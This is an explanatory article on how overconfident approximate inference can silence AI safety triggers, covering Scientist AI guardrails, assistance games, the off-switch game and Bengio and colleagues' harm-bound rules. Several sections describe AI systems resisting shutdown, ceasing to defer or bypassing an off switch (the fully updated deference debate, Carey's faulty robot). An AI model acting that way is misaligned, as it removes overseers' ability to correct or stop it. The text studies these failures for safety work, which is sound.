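# Overconfident approximate inference and AI safety rules that depend on uncertainty

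## Background on AI systems that act on their own uncertainty

Some proposals for safe artificial intelligence make a system's actions depend on how uncertain it is. If it is uncertain enough, or estimates a high enough risk of harm, it hands the decision to a person or blocks the action. A rule like this, called a safety trigger, can work only as well as the probabilities it receives. Those probabilities are usually approximations, because calculating them exactly takes too much computation. Some common approximations tend to be overconfident, so the trigger may fail to fire when it should.

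One family of proposals concerns an assistant that is uncertain about what its user wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalized this as what researchers now call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot starts with a probability distribution over possible reward functions and updates it as it watches the human. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Stuart Russell argues that such a robot will generally defer to the human, either by leaving decisions to them or by letting them stop it. The robot can treat an attempt to stop it as evidence about what the human wants, whereas a machine with a fixed objective has reason to resist interference.

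The other family concerns a predictor that is uncertain which account of the world is true. Its main example is Scientist AI, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. The system has no goals of its own. One part generates theories, meaning hypotheses about how the world works that assign probabilities to observations and to harm. Another part answers questions by averaging over those theories. The system can serve as a guardrail for an AI agent by estimating the probability that a proposed action does harm and refusing the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Averaging matters because, if two theories fit the data equally well and only one predicts harm, a system that relies on the other alone will allow the action. Scientist AI is not yet finished; *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes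 work under way at LawZero, the organisation building it.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Both designs rest on Bayes' rule. Suppose a guardrail must decide whether an agent may run a pump at full pressure, and suppose it holds just two theories: the pump is sound, or the pump has a crack. Its prior, the probabilities it starts with, is 0.8 for sound and 0.2 for cracked. A test run then passes without vibration. The likelihood is the probability that each theory gave to that observation, say 0.9 if the pump is sound and 0.4 if it has a crack. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.72 and 0.08. These add up to 0.80, and dividing each by that total gives the posterior: 0.9 for sound, 0.1 for cracked. For a theory τ and data D,

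P(τ | D) = P(τ) · P(D | τ) / Σ P(τ′) · P(D | τ′),

where the sum in the denominator runs over every theory τ′ under consideration.

Suppose full pressure bursts a sound pump with probability 0.01 and a cracked one with probability 0.60. Weighting these by the posterior gives 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.069, the posterior predictive probability of harm. With a risk threshold C of 0.05, the guardrail refuses. Of the 0.069, 0.06 comes from the theory that the pump is cracked, which is probably false. Safety triggers often depend on an unlikely theory in this way, so an error that barely changes the system's average accuracy can remove most of the estimated risk.

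That number combines two kinds of uncertainty. Doubt about whether the pump has a crack is epistemic, which means that more data, such as an X-ray of the casing, could remove it. The 60% chance that a cracked pump bursts is aleatoric, which means that it is pure chance within the theory, and the X-ray would not change it. The difference matters for deference because people can help only with what they know. An engineer who has seen the X-ray can say whether the pump is cracked, but not whether a cracked pump will burst. Bengio and colleagues (2025) add a third kind, "computational uncertainty", which shrinks with more computing but not with more data.

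### Why the exact posterior is out of reach

The denominator in Bayes' rule has one term for each candidate theory, so it becomes impossible to compute term by term when there are too many candidates. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) tested guardrails on a small gambling problem in which the unknown was a string of ten binary digits. That gave 1,024 candidates, few enough for a computer to update the probability of each one. In the Minecraft building game in *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), the assistant must work out which structure its partner wants. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, but this one has more than 10^400, too many for any computer to list.

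Hidden causes make probabilities harder to compute. In an example from Bengio and colleagues (2025), the probability that grass is wet given rain is easy to state, but the probability of rain given wet grass requires a sum over snow, sleet, sprinklers and every combination of these. When the unknowns are continuous parameters, the sum becomes an integral with one dimension per parameter. Approximating the integral on a grid with ten points per parameter takes 10^k evaluations for k parameters, and neural networks have millions of parameters or far more.

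An assistant faces a second burden because it must also plan for how its belief will change during the game. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) reports that researchers still largely consider assistance games intractable for this reason, but it identifies a special class that a computer can solve exactly.

Practical systems therefore use an approximate posterior, written q. The crudest q puts all its weight on a single theory. Variational inference picks the member of a simpler family of distributions that is closest to the true posterior, and amortized inference trains a network to return an approximate posterior in one fast pass.

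### Four ways to be wrong

A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often events happen. For example, about 70% of the events it gives a 70% probability should happen. Coverage is how often a stated credible region, or range, contains the true value. Regions labelled 95% should contain it about 95% of the time. A system is overconfident if its probabilities are closer to 0 or 1, or its ranges narrower, than the evidence supports.

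"Underdispersed" is more specific than "overconfident". The approximation q is underdispersed when it is narrower than the exact posterior or leaves out hypotheses that the exact posterior keeps. A system can be overconfident without being underdispersed, and treating the two as the same fault causes much confusion.

The first case is a posterior that is centred correctly but too narrow. An engineer's exact posterior for the load limit of a beam is bell-shaped, with a 95% range from 80 to 120 tonnes. An approximation gives a range half as wide, from 90 to 110 tonnes, so the true limit falls inside it only about 67% of the time. The error is much larger in the tail. The exact posterior gives a probability of about 7% that the beam fails below 85 tonnes, while the approximation gives less than 0.2%, which understates the risk roughly fortyfold.

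An approximate posterior q can also omit a whole hypothesis. If q drops the hypothesis that the pump is cracked, the estimated risk falls from 0.069 to 0.01, and refining the estimates for a sound pump will never restore the missing hypothesis. Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, calls this a missing mode and considers it the really serious danger. He worries less about spurious modes, where q includes a bad hypothesis, because they tend to make a guardrail too cautious, and less about slightly wrong weights, because further training can correct them.

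Miscalibration is a fault in predictions, whatever produced them. If a network outputs "2% chance of harm", one can check its calibration by counting how often harm follows such predictions, even if the network has no explicit posterior. But good calibration overall can hide large errors in particular cases. A forecaster who predicts the yearly average chance of rain every day is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell whether it will rain tomorrow. Similarly, a guardrail's predictions may match the observed frequency of harm over thousands of routine actions and still be badly wrong about the few dangerous ones.

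The last fault is a wrong model, which remains a problem even when the posterior is computed exactly. An exact posterior is correct only relative to its prior and model, so if the model is wrong, the answer will be wrong too. Bengio and colleagues (2024) note that, under independent sampling, if the true theory is missing from the set, the posterior settles on the available theories closest to the truth as data accumulate. The system therefore becomes more certain of something false.

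The block-building example of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac shows this at a small scale. A robot considers two target shapes, A and B. A person building A alone would put the next block at the side, whereas for B the side and the top are equally good, so the robot gives a side placement probability 1 under A and 0.5 under B. The robot initially gives A a probability of 0.25. The person wants A and places the block at the side. Bayes' rule raises the probability of A to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4, so the robot still favours B and completes the wrong shape. Whenever the robot's initial probability for A is below one third, no move available to the person prevents this. The robot calculates exactly, but its likelihood assumes that the person is building alone and ignores that they might choose a block to communicate the goal. A robot that interprets the same placement as a signal identifies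 the goal at once.

More computing power helps with the first two faults but not with this one. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two sources of error in its safety argument. The available computing power limits how closely the predictor matches the exact posterior, and the exact posterior may itself be mistaken because of a bad prior, a poor model or too little data.

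### The two directions of Kullback-Leibler divergence

Choosing the "closest" approximation requires a measure of distance between distributions. The usual one is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, also known as relative entropy. In words, it is the average, over hypotheses drawn from one distribution, of the logarithm of how much more probable that distribution makes them than the other does:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(h) · log [p(h) / q(h)].

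The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. KL(p ‖ q) and KL(q ‖ p) generally differ, and they penalize different errors.

Suppose the exact posterior p has two peaks, with probability 0.495 on the left, 0.01 in the middle and 0.495 on the right. Suppose also that the simpler family contains only two candidates for q, one that concentrates on the left peak and one that spreads probability evenly. The divergences, in natural logarithms, are as follows.

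| Candidate q | Left, middle, right | KL(p ‖ q) | KL(q ‖ p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peak | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Even spread | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.36 | 0.91 |

KL(p ‖ q) is an average over the exact posterior p, so it is large when q has almost no weight somewhere that p has weight. Minimizing it therefore selects the even spread over the single peak. KL(q ‖ p) is an average over the approximation q, so it is large when q puts weight in the improbable middle, but a peak that q ignores adds nothing to the sum. Minimizing it selects the single peak, which leaves out half of what the evidence allows.

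In the pump example, if q gives the cracked-pump theory zero probability, KL(p ‖ q) is infinite, but KL(q ‖ p) is only log(1/0.9), or about 0.105. Neither formula contains a term for harm, so the penalty would be the same whether the dropped theory predicted a burst pipe or a thousand deaths. Standard variational inference minimises KL(q ‖ p), mainly because a computer can calculate averages over q but not over p.

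### From a narrow posterior to a silent trigger

The worry about overconfident inference and safety is a chain with four links:

1. The approximation narrows the posterior or drops a theory from it.
2. The safety trigger reads the narrowed posterior.
3. The trigger does not fire.
4. Nobody sees that it should have.

In the pump example, suppose q gives the crack a probability of 0.01, while the exact posterior gives it 0.1. The estimated risk is then 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.60, or about 0.016. This is below the threshold of 0.05, so the agent runs the pump.

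The second link holds more or less by design. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an assistance game always has an optimal pair of strategies that depend only on the current state of the world and the robot's belief about the reward. In a system built on that result, anything lost from the belief is unavailable when the robot decides what to do.

The third link does not always hold. A threshold of 0.01 would have stopped the pump under either posterior. An approximation that dropped the theory that the pump is sound would make the guardrail refuse too much, which is a drawback but not the danger at issue. Some decisions also do not depend on the width of the belief at all. In one of their examples, the robot can make 50 paperclips and 50 staples, or 90 of either, and its final choice depends only on its average estimate of how much the human prefers paperclips. A belief that is far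 too narrow but has the right average leads to the same choice. Narrowness affects deference more, since in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, the robot's incentive to let a human stop it shrinks to zero as its belief narrows.

The fourth link separates this failure from an ordinary bug. People complain about false alarms, but a missing alarm leaves a record that looks just like a correct approval, at least until harm occurs. Checking the system from the inside may not help either. Bengio points out that drawing samples from the network does not reveal a missing mode, because the network gives that hypothesis almost no probability and so almost never produces it. He proposes searching more widely than the network's own samples would, and making the system consider every theory humans have already written down, so that it misses only what humans have also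 missed.

Bengio and colleagues (2026) also argue that, with enough computation, it becomes vanishingly rare for the predictor to be highly confident when the exact posterior is not. This argument concerns a limit that no real machine reaches. For finite machines, they propose conservative margins and abstaining when uncertainty is large. Their safety theorem does not cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation.

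## Deferring to a human and the width of the posterior

How much a robot gains by asking a person depends on how unsure the robot is, and a small game lets us calculate the gain. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a robot R one possible action, whose value to a human H is U. H knows U, but R has only a probability distribution over it. R can act at once, which yields U; do nothing, which yields 0; or defer, which means announcing the action and waiting for H to allow it or switch R off. Acting at once represents every way of bypassing the human, including disabling the off switch.

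As in any assistance game, the robot R and the human H share an objective, so R only has to decide whether H's answer is worth waiting for.

### The value of a veto

Suppose first that H is rational and allows the action exactly when U is positive. Deferring then yields U if U is positive and 0 otherwise, which is max(U, 0). If R does not ask, the best it can do is act when the average of U is positive and do nothing when it is negative, which yields max(E[U], 0). The gain from deferring is the difference:

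E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

For a Gaussian belief with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this has an exact formula. Write U = μ + σZ, where Z is a standard Gaussian variable with density φ, and let Φ(z) be the probability that Z falls below z. U is positive when Z exceeds −μ/σ, and integrating μ + σz over that range gives

E[max(U, 0)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ).

If μ is positive, R's alternative is worth μ, and subtracting it turns the first term into −μΦ(−μ/σ). If μ is negative, the alternative is worth 0 and there is nothing to subtract. Either way,

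gain = σφ(μ/σ) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ).

Suppose an assistant could clear out a user's old files. Let U be the hours this saves the user, negative if the assistant deletes something the user needed, and let the mean μ be 1. The table shows what happens as the assistant's belief narrows around that mean. The last two columns add a question that takes the user three minutes (0.05 hours) and a user who sometimes gives the wrong answer, both explained below.

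| σ | Probability that U is negative | Gain from asking, in hours | Gain if asking costs 0.05 | Highest error rate at which free asking pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.396 | 0.346 | 22% |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | 0.033 | 7.1% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.0042 | −0.046 | 0.42% |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.0000018 | −0.050 | 0.00018% |

When σ falls from 1 to 0.5, the gain falls roughly twentyfold, from five minutes to about fifteen seconds. The assistant already leans towards acting, so the user's answer helps only when it is a veto. Vetoes come from the part of the distribution below zero, which shrinks much faster than σ. If the assistant had no leaning (μ = 0), the gain would be about 0.4σ, and halving the width would only halve it. Overconfidence therefore reduces the gain from deferring most when the assistant already favours one option.

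Even in the last row, the gain from a free question is still positive. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so its average under any belief, even a badly wrong one, can't be smaller than what R expects from acting or from doing nothing. With a rational human and free questions, then, narrowing alone never gives R a reason to avoid asking. When an overconfident R does ask, its overconfidence does no harm, because H decides using the real U.

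The guarantee is weaker if the approximate posterior q gives zero probability to every negative value of U. The gain from asking is then exactly zero, so R is indifferent between asking and acting, and its choice depends on how it was programmed to break ties.

### When asking has a cost

In practice, asking takes time and attention. If it takes three minutes (0.05 hours), the assistant with σ = 1 still asks, because it expects a net gain of two minutes. The assistant with σ = 0.5 expects asking to save only fifteen seconds before subtracting those three minutes, so it deletes the files without asking.

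Suppose the exact posterior has σ = 1 but the assistant uses an approximation with σ = 0.5. The assistant has the right mean and reasons correctly from its belief, but it deletes files it should have asked about. Under the exact posterior, deleting the files does harm in 16% of such cases, and when it does harm, the average loss is about half an hour.

If a question takes a tenth as much time, 0.005 hours, the assistant with σ = 1 asks, but the one with σ = 0.5 still doesn't, because its expected gain from asking is only 0.0042 hours. At 0.004 hours per question, both ask. Shorter questions therefore protect against some overconfidence, but the protection disappears quickly as the belief narrows.

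### A human who makes mistakes

A human who sometimes answers wrongly also makes deference costly. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, model a person who picks the better option with a fixed probability and the worse one otherwise. Call the probability of a mistake ε. Deferring now yields max(U, 0) with probability 1 − ε and min(U, 0) with probability ε, and each mistake costs |U| compared with the right answer. The gain is therefore the earlier gain minus ε·E|U|, and deferring pays only if

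ε < gain ÷ E|U|.

For μ = 1 and σ = 1, the gain is 0.083 and E|U| is 1.167, so the assistant should ask as long as the user errs less than about 7.1% of the time. If σ is 0.5 instead, the limit is about 0.42%, and the assistant should no longer consult a user who is wrong 2% of the time. Few people are right more than 99.5% of the time about anything complicated, so even a moderately overconfident assistant may conclude that its user isn't worth asking.

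The model of Wängberg and colleagues works for beliefs of any shape and allows H to be more reliable about good actions than bad ones. It implies that when R leans towards acting, R should defer if the expected losses H would correctly prevent exceed the expected benefits H would mistakenly block. An overconfident belief makes R underestimate those losses but leaves its estimate of the benefits about the same.

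Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a gentler model, in which mistakes become rarer as more is at stake. For a Gaussian belief they prove that

gain = σ² · E[slope] − |μ| · P(correction).

The slope measures how quickly H's probability of allowing the action rises with U, and a correction is any case where H overrules R's best guess. As σ shrinks to zero, the first term vanishes, but the second remains as long as H sometimes overrules R by mistake. A sufficiently certain robot therefore stops deferring, which is sometimes the right result. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

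Making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants can also reduce its value to the customer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who could set the width of the robot's belief, and the average value to the customer was highest when that width matched the true Bayesian posterior. A wider belief gave the robot more reason to defer but made it less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it had to choose from.

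The essay *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the formal name for assistance games) examines three assumptions behind the original result: that the game happens once, that the human is rational and that feedback is free. Small changes to these assumptions can produce agents that resist correction. The essay suggests treating corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction, as a matter of degree, and argues that near-corrigible behaviour may still protect against the worst outcomes.

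### A robot that learns what a person prefers

In the examples so far, the robot's belief is given. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the robot learns its belief. In a signalling game, one player has private information and sends a message, which the other player uses to choose an action. Here the human's private information is a utility function, and the message is a list of comparisons between options. In the paper's running example, the options are risotto recipes with different amounts of butter, and the message records which recipe the cook prefers in each pair.

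The robot starts with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, and updates it on these comparisons. It then considers a new option x against the status quo o, and can implement x, keep o, or propose x and let the human choose. The human is only roughly rational. Random noise shifts each option's utility before she compares them, so she mostly makes mistakes when the options have similar value.

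Proposition 4.1, their main result, covers four cases.

| | Robot certain of the human's utility | Robot uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Human rational | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| Human makes mistakes | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring is optimal if its expected payoff is at least as high as the alternatives |

So if the human can err, uncertainty is necessary for deference but not sufficient. In the formal game, a robot that is certain knows the utility function perfectly, but Benavoli and colleagues point out that the result depends only on whether the posterior is a single point, so a robot that is certain and wrong behaves the same way. If sending a message also reduces the payoff, a robot that is certain never defers, even to a perfectly rational human. They conclude that people who value the off switch shouldn't penalise the robot for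 asking. The human has no reason to lie in her message, since the robot is trying to maximise her payoff.

They then tested how the choice of approximation affects deference. In each of 1,000 simulations they drew a random utility function, generated 30 noisy preferences from it, and calculated the robot's best decision under four versions of the posterior:

- A point estimate, the single most probable utility function, which carries no uncertainty. They treat it as equivalent to fitting an ordinary neural network.
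- The Laplace approximation, a Gaussian centred on that same point, with its width taken from the curvature of the posterior there.
- Expectation propagation, a Gaussian whose mean and covariance come from a procedure called moment matching.
- A skewed Gaussian process, which has the exact posterior's asymmetric shape and requires sampling.

The robot with the point estimate never deferred. The other three did, and the researchers call the differences between them "relatively small". They conclude that being approximately Bayesian is better than ignoring uncertainty. Their bar chart shows the share of each decision without printed percentages, but its scale ends at about 50%, so the robot that never deferred must have split its decisions roughly evenly between implementing x and keeping o.

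The experiment supports that conclusion when the robot has no uncertainty at all, but it provides much weaker evidence about milder overconfidence. None of the four approximations was deliberately made too narrow, and the two Gaussian ones may have been accurate on a problem of this size. Two robots may also each defer in 30% of cases but not in the same ones, so similar totals don't imply similar decisions. Finally, the robot's prior was of the same family as the process that generated the utilities, which the researchers consider unlikely in practice.

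Their formula for the payoff can answer the question that the experiment leaves open. Let m be the robot's average estimate of how much better x is than o, w the standard deviation of that estimate, and n the standard deviation of the noise on each option. The gain from deferring is

(w²/S) · φ(m/S) − |m| · Φ(−|m|/S), with S = √(w² + 2n²).

Without noise, this is the off-switch formula again. With n = 1, as in the simulations, and an exact posterior with w = 2, the robot defers whenever it expects a difference of less than about 2.5 in either direction. If an approximation halves w, the robot defers only when the expected difference is below about 0.6. A robot that expects x to be better by 1 would ask under the exact posterior, which gives a 31% probability that x is actually worse. Under the narrower posterior it goes ahead without asking, so halving the width removes deference from many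 of the cases where it matters.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), a later paper by the same researchers, describes another way a robot may stop deferring to humans. People often judge options by several standards and find some pairs incomparable. If a survey forces them to choose anyway, they may answer differently on different days. The robot treats this inconsistency as human error, and the more error it sees, the less reason it has to defer.

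### When the exact posterior becomes narrow

Computing the posterior exactly would remove the approximation error, but the robot might still stop deferring, because a robot that keeps learning will eventually have little left to ask. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents both sides through an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell.

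In the article's example, an AI has three equally probable theories of what humans want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer lunges for the off switch, which is strong evidence against the first theory. The AI could now pick one of the remaining two, with an even chance of being right, or split its production between them. It could also let itself be switched off, so that humans can pursue what they want. If, by the AI's own standard, what humans would do is at least half as good as what the AI would do if it knew the right theory, allowing the shutdown is better than guessing.

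Yudkowsky's side adds that the AI could also refuse to be switched off, keep studying humans until it has settled the question, and then pursue the answer itself. By the AI's own standard, this is better than deferring to humans. If none of its initial theories was correct, it ends up confidently pursuing a wrong goal, such as making red paperclips. An AI that can foresee this outcome has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

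Russell replies that "keep observing" is itself an action, so the off-switch argument applies to it too. Unless the AI is certain that humans would let it go on observing, it does better to announce the plan and let them veto it. He also objects that the paperclip example depends on a prior that gives zero probability to everything humans actually want. With a prior that includes the truth, the AI would start out cautious and converge on the right answer. He argues that even if the prior excluded the truth but allowed something 0.1% different, humans would still be far better off than without the AI's help.

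Yudkowsky answers that an AI stops exploring when more information is no longer worth the effort of getting it, which can happen well before it is certain. He expects that an AI using any learning rule people can currently write down would by then have settled on something far from human values. A perfect rule would produce an AI that nobody needs to switch off, but not one that would let people correct a mistake in the rule.

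According to Astral Codex Ten, the disagreement is about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model that no evidence would correct. That seems right, though the structure of the game matters too. Russell's argument holds within the off-switch game because the human is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this is an important limitation, because a robot with other sources might have an incentive to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Yudkowsky's objection applies to that wider setting.

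### When the model is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs cases in which the robot's uncertainty makes no difference. A parameter θ, equally likely to be 0 or 1, determines what the human wants. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. A safe alternative is always worth 1. In 10% of cases, a programming error flips a sign, and the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ.

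A robot with this fault considers the risky action better than the safe one for either value of θ, so it will take the risky action whatever the human recommends and however uncertain it is about θ. The fault coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of games, and these games contribute −2.5 to the expected score. Even if every other game earned the maximum of 2, the expected score would be 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6, so no human strategy can make the game worth playing.

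Adding an off switch that the robot may choose to obey does not help, since the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it. If the programmers hard-code obedience instead, the human can ask for the safe action and shut down any robot that refuses. This strategy earns 0.9 on average. But if the robot can avoid the switch, it does, and the problem returns. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when it works properly. Carey also tried compensating the robot for what it would lose by shutting down. That worked if avoiding the switch carried a small penalty, and failed if it carried a small benefit.

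Checking the robot's model first doesn't necessarily help. Milli and colleagues proposed that a robot obey for a trial period, test whether its model predicts the human's instructions, and defer permanently if the model fails. Carey imagines a robot whose software treats a good action and a bad one as the same. It predicts the human's choices perfectly, passes the test, and then performs the bad action every time.

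A bug this serious would threaten almost any design, but Carey argues that it still counts against assistance games because people want an off switch precisely for the occasions when everything else has failed. The theorems about deference do not cover those occasions, because they assume a correct prior and a correct reward function. *Human Control* (2023) makes such assumptions explicit, proving that an assistance-game agent obeys shutdown if, among other conditions, it knows the human's preferences from its observations and the human never requests shutdown needlessly. The agent in that theorem is completely certain of the human's preferences, and it obeys because its beliefs about them are correct.

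### Telling approximation error apart

We can tell whether an approximation is at fault by working out what the robot would do with the exact posterior. Suppose the file-clearing assistant has σ = 0.5 and stops asking its user. If the exact posterior has σ = 1, the approximation caused the failure, and a better one would make the assistant start asking again. If the assistant reached σ = 0.5 by watching its user for a year and updating correctly, the risk of harm really is 2.3% given its model, and it is right not to ask, according to the theory. In Carey's game, the faulty robot would ignore its instructions under any posterior over θ, including the exact one.

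These assistants look the same from the outside because each one acts without asking. But they need different remedies, since more computing power can help only the first.

In practice the faults can overlap. Carey points out that any approximation has to preserve the robot's ability to learn whatever might matter later. If an approximation permanently rules out what the human wants, the robot can't learn it from further observations, just as it couldn't if the prior had excluded it from the start.

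Several designs try to make shutdown independent of the robot's uncertainty. Carey recommends a small, separately verified module that can override the robot's actions, and incentives for the robot to leave the module in place. In their later paper, Benavoli and colleagues give shutdown instructions absolute priority over every other task. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* divides the agent's utility into five separate parts with strict priorities among them. Deference is one part and keeping the off switch accessible is another, so neither has to come from uncertainty about what the human wants. However, the part that limits side effects still uses the agent's beliefs.

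## Refusing an action and the theories that remain plausible

A guardrail blocks an action based on its own estimate of the harm, without asking a person. When its theories make different predictions about the harm, it needs a rule for combining them into one number. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues (2024) compare several such rules and prove guarantees for two of them.

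The argument begins with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the available data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. Averaging their estimates of harm gives each member an equal vote, which works if the majority agrees with the correct member. But suppose nine of ten members put the chance of harm at 0.1% and the tenth puts it at 30%. The average is about 3%, so a guardrail with a risk threshold C of 5% allows the action. If the tenth member is right, the real risk is six times the threshold. To be sure of staying below the threshold, the guardrail has to use the highest estimate.

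Some theories fit the data much better than others, and almost any action looks dangerous under some far-fetched theory. A guardrail that refused an action whenever any theory predicted harm would refuse almost every action. It has to consider both how much harm a theory predicts and how plausible the theory is.

### Three rules for the same evidence

Suppose an agent proposes to install a software update on a hospital's computers, and the guardrail uses three theories. The update may be routine (posterior 0.90, harm probability 0.01), conflict with some older machines (0.08 and 0.05), or have a fault that stops the drug pumps (0.02 and 0.90). The risk threshold C is 0.02.

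The averaging rule is the one from the pump example. Here it gives 0.009 + 0.004 + 0.018 = 0.031, so the guardrail refuses.

To find a theory that is both cautious and plausible, the product rule picks the one with the highest product of posterior and harm probability. Here that is the fault theory, with a product of 0.018. The guardrail then compares that theory's harm probability, 0.90, with C and refuses the action.

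The worst-case rule first selects a set of plausible theories. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps the nth theory if

P(τₙ | D) ≥ α · [P(τ₁ | D) + … + P(τₙ | D)],

where α is the plausibility cut-off. With α = 0.01, the fault theory needs a posterior of at least 0.01. It has 0.02, so it stays in the set. The guardrail then uses the highest harm probability in the set, 0.90, and refuses. If α is 1, only the most probable theory remains. As α shrinks, the set grows and the guardrail becomes more cautious.

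### When the data are independent

Bengio and colleagues prove in their Proposition 3.3 that, from some point on, the harm probability used by the product rule is at least as high as the true one for every action. They assume that the true theory has a prior above zero, that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and that no two theories give the same probabilities to all observations.

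The proof uses the fact that, with independent data, the posterior concentrates on the true theory, which eventually becomes and remains the most probable. Any other theory then has a lower posterior, so its posterior times its predicted harm can exceed the true theory's only if it predicts more harm.

The theorem does not specify when that point is reached. Each observation raises the logarithm of the ratio between the posterior of the true theory τ* and that of a rival τ by KL(τ* ‖ τ) on average. In the hospital example, the routine theory starts out 45 times as probable as the fault theory, a gap of 3.8 in natural logarithms. If the fault theory is true and gains an average of 0.1 per observation, it needs about 38 observations to become as probable as the routine theory. Until then, the product rule may pick a theory that predicts too little harm.

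The conditions also exclude cases where two theories agree about everything the system can observe and disagree only about harm. No amount of data can separate such theories. The conditions require independent observations, which an agent rarely has, because what it sees depends on what it did before.

The condition on the prior also matters. In one of the paper's examples, a coin is fair, but the prior gives weight to only two theories, that the coin lands heads with probability p and that it does so with probability 1 − p. If p is 0.7, then after 55 heads in 100 tosses, an ordinary result for a fair coin, the exact posterior favours the 0.7 theory by almost 4,800 to 1. As the tosses continue, the posterior keeps swinging between near-certainty in one false theory and near-certainty in the other.

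### Keeping the true theory in the set

The worst-case rule needs neither independent data nor distinct theories. Its guarantee, Proposition 4.5, starts from a tolerated probability of failure, δ. If the true theory has a prior above zero and

α < δ · P(τ*),

then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the plausible set at every step. Whenever it is in the set, the worst case over the set is at least as high as the true probability of harm. The allowance δ covers the guardrail's whole lifetime, so it does not accumulate from one decision to the next.

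The proof uses the fact that the inverse of the true theory's posterior is a supermartingale, meaning it does not rise on average from one step to the next. Suppose the pump in the earlier example has a crack. The prior for a crack was 0.2, so the inverse starts at 5. A cracked pump passes the test with probability 0.4, and a pass lowers the posterior to 0.1 and raises the inverse to 10. It fails with probability 0.6, and a failure raises the posterior to 0.6 and lowers the inverse to 1.67. The average inverse after the test is therefore 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1.67 = 5, the same as before the test.

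The same cancellation happens for any theories. Averaging over the next observation z, with the probabilities that the true theory gives it,

Let τ* be the true theory and D the data so far, and suppose the next observation z is drawn from P(z | τ*, D). Under exact Bayesian updating, the inverse of the true theory's posterior probability does not increase on average, because E[1 / P(τ* | D, z)] = Σ P(z | τ*, D) · P(z | D) / [P(τ* | D) · P(z | τ*, D)] ≤ 1 / P(τ* | D). The sum is over the observations possible under τ*. The factor P(z | τ*, D) cancels, and the remaining probabilities P(z | D) add up to at most 1.

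The true theory's probability for z appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. This leaves the old inverse times a sum of probabilities, and that sum cannot exceed 1.

Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, then limits the probability that the posterior falls far. A positive quantity that does not rise on average has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues compare the quantity to a share price. If such a rise were more likely than this, an investor could buy at the start, sell once the price had multiplied by 1/δ, and expect a profit, which is impossible if the price does not rise on average. So the true theory's posterior falls below δ times its prior with probability at most δ. As long as the posterior stays above that level, it is also above α, and the theory stays in the set.

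In general, this limit on how far the true theory's posterior can fall cannot be tightened. Suppose the true theory gives the first observation a probability of δ, a rival theory makes it certain, and the two make the same predictions afterwards. If the observation occurs, it is misleading evidence, and a system that updates correctly will lower the true theory's posterior to roughly δ times its prior, provided the prior was small. The posterior then stays there, because later observations don't favor either theory.

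The condition on α is strict. With δ = 5%, the hospital guardrail's cut-off of 0.01 is justified only if the true theory has a prior above 0.2. If 1,024 theories have equal priors, α must be below about 0.00005. Proposition 4.3 gives a weaker bound without a cut-off by dividing the highest product of posterior and harm by δ · P(τ*). In the hospital example, with a prior of 0.2 on the true theory, this bound is 0.018 / 0.01 = 1.8, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

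### Pessimistic agents

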